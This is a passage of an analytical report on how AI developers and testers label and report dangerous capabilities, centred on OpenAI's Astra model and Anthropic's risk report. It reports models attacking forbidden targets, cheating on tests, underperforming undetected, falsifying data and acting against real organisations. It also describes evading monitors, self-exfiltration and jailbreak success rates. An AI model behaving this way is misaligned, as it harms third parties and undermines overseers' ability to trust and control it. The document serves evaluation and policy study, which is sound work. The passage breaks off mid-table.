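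The working attacks were the important new evidence. Strong scores had been enough that OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, but a working attack on a hardened product directly demonstrates part of what the definition of Critical describes. It demonstrates only part because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described its own experts' tests on one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two sets of tests used different targets. But OpenAI's conclusion seems to depend heavily on its own tests, and it still had to judge that they were enough to classify Astra as Critical.

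### Three earlier labels

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards in place, although it did not know whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that requires them. It described the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before releasing Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them, but the company thought its next models were increasingly likely to.

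A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted those words and asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that a company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but a company that applies them provisionally can maintain that it has not triggered any other promise that takes effect only when a model reaches ASL-3. Anthropic replaced its thresholds in February 2026, so it may never settle whether Opus 4 crossed the old ASL-3 threshold.

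**ChatGPT agent, July 2025.** OpenAI gave this product, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, a High label for biology. Fortune (2025) had reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the product appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's definition of High.

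OpenAI has not resolved that doubt for the models that followed. It used almost the same sentence for GPT-5 a month later, and Astra's biology label was still precautionary in September 2026. By then OpenAI thought two of its four tests for High might have become too easy to be useful and was considering retiring them.

**GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026.** In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November on capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company began planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that it treated as High. The puzzle scores did not establish whether such a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit attacks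 on defended targets.

Later evidence supports this label better than the two biology labels, though indirectly. In August 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at" High, a firmer phrase than "treated as". It then retired its capture-the-flag tests because newer models had come close to the maximum score. These facts show that OpenAI was right about where its models were heading, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached High in February.

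Doubts about Astra's hacking ability lasted less than four weeks, while doubts about biology have lasted more than a year. This is partly because testers can try an exploit on a computer in a closed laboratory and see whether it works. Nobody can ethically let novices finish making a weapon to see whether a chatbot helps, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps and then argue about how well the results carry over. Precautionary labels in biology will probably keep lasting longer for this reason.

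### How the caveat disappeared

Within a day of OpenAI's August statement, some journalists had presented its uncertain assessment as definite. On 8 August, the technology site iClarified ran the headline *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), although its summary of the article correctly reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Park (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, wrote beneath the headline that Astra had "crossed into" Critical capabilities, but quoted OpenAI's actual position further down. In the body of *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026), Techlusive wrongly attributed to OpenAI the claim that Astra had reached the threshold.

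Better-known outlets also made this error. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune on 18 August, reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. According to its own post that day, OpenAI had determined only that Astra models "may have" a critical level of ability. Forlini also paraphrased Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as assuming that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI may have been less careful when speaking to reporters than in its post.

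Other articles kept the caveat. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* did so with only the word "possible". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stated explicitly that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

Policymakers could have read either version. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press report on the US congressman's website, described the threat as one the model "potentially poses". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a public database of AI incidents that includes an AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). The entry's summary keeps the word "may", but the explanation beneath it describes Astra as having these abilities.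 The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

The same thing happened to the biology label in 2025. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* instead said there was no direct evidence that the model had already enabled severe harm. It also claimed that testing had revealed the model could assist non-experts, which OpenAI had not been sure of.

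OpenAI's wording in these announcements makes the mistake easy. "Critical" is short and alarming enough for a headline, but the doubt is all in the words around it. The title of the company's 18 August post, about "an era of cyber-critical capabilities", didn't help. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whose comment appears in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, wrote that the company had "classified" ChatGPT agent as High, although the official wording was that it had decided to "treat" the launch as High.

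The August headlines matched OpenAI's later judgement, but their writers could not have known that they would. The headlines could also have misled readers about OpenAI's obligations. A legislative aide who believed on 8 August that OpenAI had declared Astra Critical could have concluded that the company was breaking its own rule on halting development by continuing some work on the model. OpenAI could reduce this confusion by giving unresolved cases a separate name, as Google DeepMind does with its alert threshold. One option is "Provisionally Critical", which is short enough for most headlines.

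### Routine, publicity and the cost of waiting

OpenAI's biology label has become almost routine. OpenAI gave it to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra as a precaution. By the end of 2025, the company was also planning as though any new model might be High in cybersecurity. If every new flagship model has the same label, a legislator can't use it to tell which model deserves more attention.

A company can repeat a label in good faith, because if it can't rule out an ability in one model, it will seldom be able to rule it out in a more capable successor. It has also already built the safeguards, so C_over is lower for the next model and so is the cut-off. Repetition doesn't weaken the safeguards, since a classifier blocks the same requests whether or not the label is expected. But readers learn less from a label they expect. OpenAI could make its labels somewhat more informative again by withdrawing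 one when better evidence allows it, and it has left this possibility open for Astra's biology label.

A more awkward objection is that the warnings are also publicity, because a company that calls its model dangerous is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI took its biology warning to Axios in June 2025 and did the same with its cybersecurity forecast, which Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Axios was also the first to report OpenAI's doubts about Astra. The slowdown then earned OpenAI some credit for caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents it as a reversal of roles with Anthropic, traditionally the more publicly cautious of the two.

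Good publicity lowers C_over. If a company gained more from the attention than it lost from the delay, C_over would be negative, and the company would want the label whatever the tests showed. Outsiders can therefore look at what a company gives up when it applies a label. The December 2025 forecast concerned future models and required little of OpenAI. The August 2026 announcement came with paused work and a delayed release, and OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also acknowledged the restrictions would hinder some legitimate security work. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and some of the spending was part of a wider tightening of security after the Hugging Face break-in, but a company that wanted only publicity could have gotten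 it while giving up less.

A developer could avoid both problems by waiting for proof, but it would then apply the safeguards late. OpenAI would have run Astra, which it later judged to be Critical, for 25 days without the extra controls it introduced on 7 August. In biology, the proof has still not arrived, so ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra would all have gone on sale without the safeguards that High requires. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to create severe biological harm, but he thought that releasing it without comprehensive protection would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, recommended the decision to label without definitive evidence as an example for other developers.

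Techlusive reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI should have paused Astra earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Astra played no part in the break-in, but another OpenAI model did, which showed that the company could underestimate what its systems would do. That was a reason to raise the estimated probability that the next model was dangerous, even before its test results came back.

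The case against waiting is a convincing argument for early safeguards but a weaker one for a public label, because a company could switch on the same safeguards and tell nobody. A public label does let outsiders check whether the company does what its framework requires. It also creates a risk that the company will leave the question open indefinitely, since a provisional label has no expiry date and further tests are expensive. A developer could limit that risk by stating, when it applies the label, what evidence would lead it to confirm or remove the label and when it expects to have that evidence. For Astra's biology label, OpenAI has named the laboratory studies that might change its mind but has not given a date.

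## The conditions attached to evaluation results

In September 2026, two organisations reported on whether OpenAI's Astra model would attack computers it had no permission to access while it worked on a hard hacking exercise. OpenAI saw no such attacks in its own test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both findings can be correct because each is a conditional result, one that holds only under stated test conditions. A policymaker who hears the findings without those conditions can't tell which is closer to what the model would do for a customer.

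Nine conditions account for most of these differences. (STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks for more detail.)

| Condition | Overstates danger in real use when | Understates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testers use a version that refuses less than the public one | The released version is more capable than the tested one |
| Safeguards | Testers switch them off and the public can't | Testers leave them on and attackers get past them |
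| Elicitation | Testers use tools or budgets that attackers lack | Testers stop early or use poor tools |
| Test environment | The simulated target has no defenders | Real targets are weaker, or a person guides the model |
| Scoring rule | One success in many attempts earns full marks | Refusals or shortcuts count as inability |
| Comparison group | People without the model also lack ordinary resources | People without the model have unusually good help |
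| Contamination | The model remembers answers from its training data | Rarely |
| Awareness of testing | The model attacks because it thinks nothing is real | The model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching |
| Date | Defenders have since fixed the flaws | Newer models have since arrived |

### The model and its protections

Outside testers often receive a version of the model that the public never gets. When AISI published results in December for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Astra, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky cybersecurity help. Results from a less guarded version overstate what an ordinary customer can obtain, but they are the right results for judging what someone who stole the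 model's files could do with them.

Developers also build "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI used one to check whether refusals made Astra seem less capable in biology than it was. On the protein test described earlier, the ordinary version scored 0.40, well below the provisional threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, so refusals don't explain the low score.

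AISI's 29.2% figure comes from a test with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI set up a simulated hacking exercise that was difficult, where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models played the part of the tools and the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise through software they rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

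OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so 29.2% probably overstates the rate for the public product. But without a test that has the classifiers running, there is no basis for assuming the true rate is zero. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate itself because all three faced the same kind of test. Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The figure also indicates what could happen if the classifiers failed or the developer did not run them. Anthropic, for example, did not run classifiers on its contractor conversations.

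Testing with the safeguards on can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one forbidden answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This calculation exaggerates the weakness, because real attempts are not independent and there are further safeguards behind the model's refusals. Even so, a refusal rate per attempt is a poor measure of how well a model resists an attacker who can keep trying for days.

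Some customers also have permission to do more than others. OpenAI noted beside its September charts that Astra's hacking scores reflected access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security work, rather than the default product. According to the system card, Astra with default settings completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate rose from 5% to 90%, so most of the difference between the two settings comes from permission rather than skill.

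The Daybreak Blue scores therefore greatly overstate what an anonymous customer can do with Astra. They are about right for an approved user, or for a criminal who takes over an approved user's account. OpenAI includes such takeovers in its threat model.

### Effort and budget

Weak elicitation almost always makes a model look less dangerous than it is. In OpenAI's test on a hardened browser, Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked only on a build that lacked some of the product's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

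Testers usually limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, can be used in a run. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, and the model was still making more progress with larger budgets at that limit. The limit can also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its February 2026 estimate of growth in cyber ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network later used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.

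The median run with 73.1 million tokens cost $168, which an attacker could plausibly spend, although in some cases few attackers would spend as much as a government laboratory.

### The simulated target

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research. A model starts with no login details and must gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI did not plant a route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

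Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company for several reasons. The machines had automated protection, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI acknowledged that the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

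Other features of the test suggest that the models could be more dangerous in real use. No person guided them, and AISI thinks a human helper could improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK business networks on their own. But he warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

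The direction of the error therefore depends on the target. Zero Energy probably overstates the danger to a bank with round-the-clock security staff, and may well understate the danger to a small firm with old machines that nobody updates.

A test can also miss an ability if its environment is badly matched to that ability. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

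Results also depend on the instructions given to the model. In early results from its supply-chain test, which OpenAI published in the system card, AISI counted attacks in 60 of 499 runs when it did not tell the model whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when it ruled out access more explicitly. AISI was still running further experiments, so these counts and the later 29.2% are separate measurements. A test with vague instructions overstates the danger when a customer writes careful ones, though many customers do not.

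AISI has evidence that models also misbehave like this outside simulations. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and left the live internet connected. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. OpenAI wrote that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

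### What counts as a success

METR (2026) obtained three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

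| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the run as a success overstates its ability, because finding the answer to a programming task is easier than writing the program. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

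METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so quoting "11.3 hours" by itself to policymakers omits METR's caveat. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined cheated in its cyber tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure works especially badly for hacking tests. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the exercise, but it has also broken into a computer, and a report that records only "failed" omits this most worrying part of the run.

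Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On OpenAI's test of hands-on biology knowledge, Astra gave 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. Its score is 63% if the 16 count as wrong and 90% if they count as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out, which would give 86% here (38 of 44). SecureBio's scores and OpenAI's adjusted ones therefore measure different quantities.

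Evaluators must also decide how to score repeated attempts. Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Nine in ten is the more relevant figure if an attacker can retry undetected, and 59% is more relevant if the attacker would be detected after one attempt.

An overall score can also hide large differences in difficulty between challenges. On a different set of Irregular's challenges, involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. With more easy challenges in the set, the same model would have received a higher overall score.

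### Compared with whom?

The result of an uplift trial depends on both the model and the comparison group. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a laboratory trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had ordinary internet resources. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

Those percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The researchers pooled the results for the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the likelihood of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

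It is therefore accurate to say that the trial found no clear uplift, but not that it showed AI gives no uplift. A group with web access is a fair comparison for most policy questions, because a real novice would have it too. If Hong and colleagues had denied that group the internet, they would probably have measured more uplift and overstated what AI adds. The trial's setting could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. It gave novices a working laboratory, which many would-be attackers lack, but an attacker might be more determined than a volunteer and spend longer on the work.

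Developers often compare a model with experts instead. For another biology test, OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 scientists with doctorates. In a group of 12, that percentile depends mostly on the second- and third-best scores. A different group could have moved the threshold by several points, and a weaker group would have lowered it, making the same model look more dangerous.

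### Remembered answers

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's answers, or something close to them. It usually makes the model look more capable than it is.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI doubted that score. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's replacement benchmark, which used 20 newer flaws, so memory can't account for its whole advantage.

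But memorised flaws are also useful to a real attacker. Many organisations are slow to install updates, and a model could attack them using a published flaw without having to find a new one. A contaminated score therefore overstates the danger to fully updated systems but may be quite realistic for neglected ones.

A test can also accidentally reveal information about its answers. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins in each group of five that bound to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that each group contained exactly one. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

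### When the model suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that looked for deception and sabotage, found this in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. At another high setting, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

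In tests of behaviour, awareness of being tested most often makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that expects to be graded has a reason to behave well. OpenAI tried to check for this effect by replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

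This is decent evidence that awareness did not cause the improvement in that simulation. But it covers only suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra had become less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

The 29.2% result from AISI's supply-chain test may instead overstate the danger, because Astra may have attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no one could get hurt. It frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems. A model that justifies attacks this way is safe only if it is always right about what is real. AISI can't yet determine how much Astra's belief that it was in a simulation influenced its behavior.

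Awareness of being tested could also lower a model's scores on capability tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Underperforming on instruction is different from doing so unprompted, but the finding gives testers less reason to rely on monitoring, one of the checks they would use to catch unprompted underperformance.

### How quickly results go out of date

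As test results age, they mostly understate danger, because newer models arrive and people find better ways to use existing models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate that would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so it gives a legislator very little information about what a novice could do with Astra.

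Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Results from testing a closed model with its safeguards off overstate what a customer can do with it today, but within a year those results may fairly describe an open-weight model, whose safeguards the user can remove.

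Some results apply less over time. OpenAI and Irregular had reported, or were reporting, the flaws Astra discovered to the affected software makers, and each attack will stop working on updated systems once the makers fix the flaw. Developers also revise their documents. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the system card because it had set up the tests wrongly, and it warns that scores from older system cards are not directly comparable with new ones.

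### What a small number of runs can show

Even under ideal conditions, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% or 50% could easily produce the same count, which would naturally be reported as "30%".

A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the number of runs n, the observed rate p and the constant z = 1.96:

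(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this becomes:

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. With 12 successes in 40 runs, the observed rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to between 18% and 45%. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many runs, which is expensive when one run lasts many hours. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

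A test with zero successes requires a different calculation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/n when n is reasonably large. Zero successes in 100 runs is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

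OpenAI's statement that Astra made no attempts to attack forbidden targets is a result of this kind. The company took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that copy took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the copy in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

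OpenAI gave these results as percentages without the number of runs, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of it. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time. Even one success in fewer than 75 runs would round to a higher percentage, so there were probably at least 75 runs, and the true attack rate could be as high as 3/75, or 4%. OpenAI also reported that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. If that percentage covers the same runs, there were at least 400, and the upper limit falls to about 0.75%.

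Both limits are far below 56%, so Astra clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. But a rate of 0.75% would still mean 750 attacks in 100,000 similar runs. The calculation also assumes independent runs, and repeated attempts at the same few problems provide less information than independent runs would.

Apollo's results show how easily a small test can miss a rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's observed rate, a test of only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰).

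OpenAI's zero result came from a test with two planted services and one kind of hacking problem, and repeating that test more times would not make the result apply to other situations. OpenAI warns that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. When AISI changed the situation, it found attacks in 29.2% of runs, a difference far too large for OpenAI's sampling error to explain.

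### Putting the result and its conditions in one sentence

A policymaker rarely has time for a list of conditions, and a list at the end of a document soon gets separated from the number it qualifies. It is safer to put the most important conditions in the same sentence as the result:

> In [month and year], [tester] found that [model and version], with [safeguards and access] and [tools and budget], achieved [outcome, as scored] in [number] of [number] runs ([95% interval]) against [test environment], compared with [baseline]; [any known doubt about the result].

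The Zero Energy result shows what this adds. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time in its headline and explains further down that this was the fastest run, while the median took about 15 hours. The headline also leaves out the disabled safeguards and the missing defenders. In the form above, the result becomes:

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of a small simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs (95% interval: 76% to 100%). It reported no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's cyber safeguards were disabled, and it had no human help and used a median of 73 million tokens. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended.

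That is too long for a headline, so a minister's briefing could shorten it to "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network every time, but nobody was defending it."

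## Verdicts in words such as "very low" and "low"

To reach a risk verdict such as "low", a developer has to combine many test results with assumptions about attackers, safeguards and its own staff, then choose a word for the overall risk. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 lays out much of that reasoning.

### From eight claims to one word

Anthropic considers three threat models in the August report. Misaligned AI systems might do damage on their own initiative, AI might automate research faster than society can handle, or people might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats, and thezvi called this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

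The argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic defines a model's processing as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the rules Anthropic has written for Claude. Honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, do not count as misalignment. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model could quietly hold back effort on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

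Anthropic treats risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after safeguards have stopped what they can. It divides the risk from the eight pathways into parts, and each part has three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

One part covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The rest covers unknown misalignment, which may be pervasive (showing up across a broad range of situations) or context-dependent (showing up only in some). Anthropic grades the pieces in words, which thezvi sets out claim by claim:

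| Claim | What Anthropic is judging | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether models have strong "covert capabilities", the skills needed to hide misbehaviour | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Whether unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 |
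| 5 | Whether safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Whether they would stop it from pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Whether the eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose | Low |

For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on Claim 3, that the problem probably doesn't exist. It has less confidence in its safeguards here, and thezvi has even less. He rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has, by definition, already escaped detection.

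Probabilities given in words are harder to multiply than numbers. Suppose two readers accept Anthropic's claims as written, but one takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and the other takes it to mean 10%. Suppose also that the first thinks "somewhat likely" to be stopped leaves 30% of the harm, and the second thinks it leaves 50%. The first would then expect 0.03% of the potential harm and the second 5%, about 170 times as much.

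The eight claims also depend on one another and might all fail together, so they give much less protection than independent claims would. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too. A model that could hide its behaviour well would pass audits and avoid the monitors, so a clean record would no longer be good evidence for Claims 3 and 4.

Anthropic has to add up the separate risks, and the total can't be lower than the largest of them. It concluded from Claims 1 to 6 that the risk from the eight pathways was "very low". But Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately created misalignment at "low", and thezvi points out that this alone sets a minimum of "low" for the total. Anthropic may have used "low" in Claim 8 loosely, to mean "low or less", but outsiders can't tell because there is no published boundary between "low" and "very low".

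### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment verdict to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", which was the February verdict. Anthropic therefore raised the verdict because it had become less sure of its arguments.

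The Next Web oversimplifies in describing this as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence, because the incidents were new evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. Claim 5 depends on Anthropic noticing, since it rests in part on the argument that a model would need to think about harmful actions often enough to get caught at least once. But thezvi points to evaluations in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. This doesn't show that Claude had a hidden agenda, but it does mean that Anthropic's seeing nothing worse is weaker evidence that nothing worse happened.

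People inside Anthropic disagreed about the change. The company gave a Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and Slack channels and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision to raise the verdict as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways. An AI model's account of a staff argument is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic's choice to publish the review lends it some support.

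Raising a risk level because of doubt can be perfectly sound. If risk means expected harm, the chance that the company's argument is wrong belongs in the calculation. The trouble is that two very different situations then get the same word, as in this invented example:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
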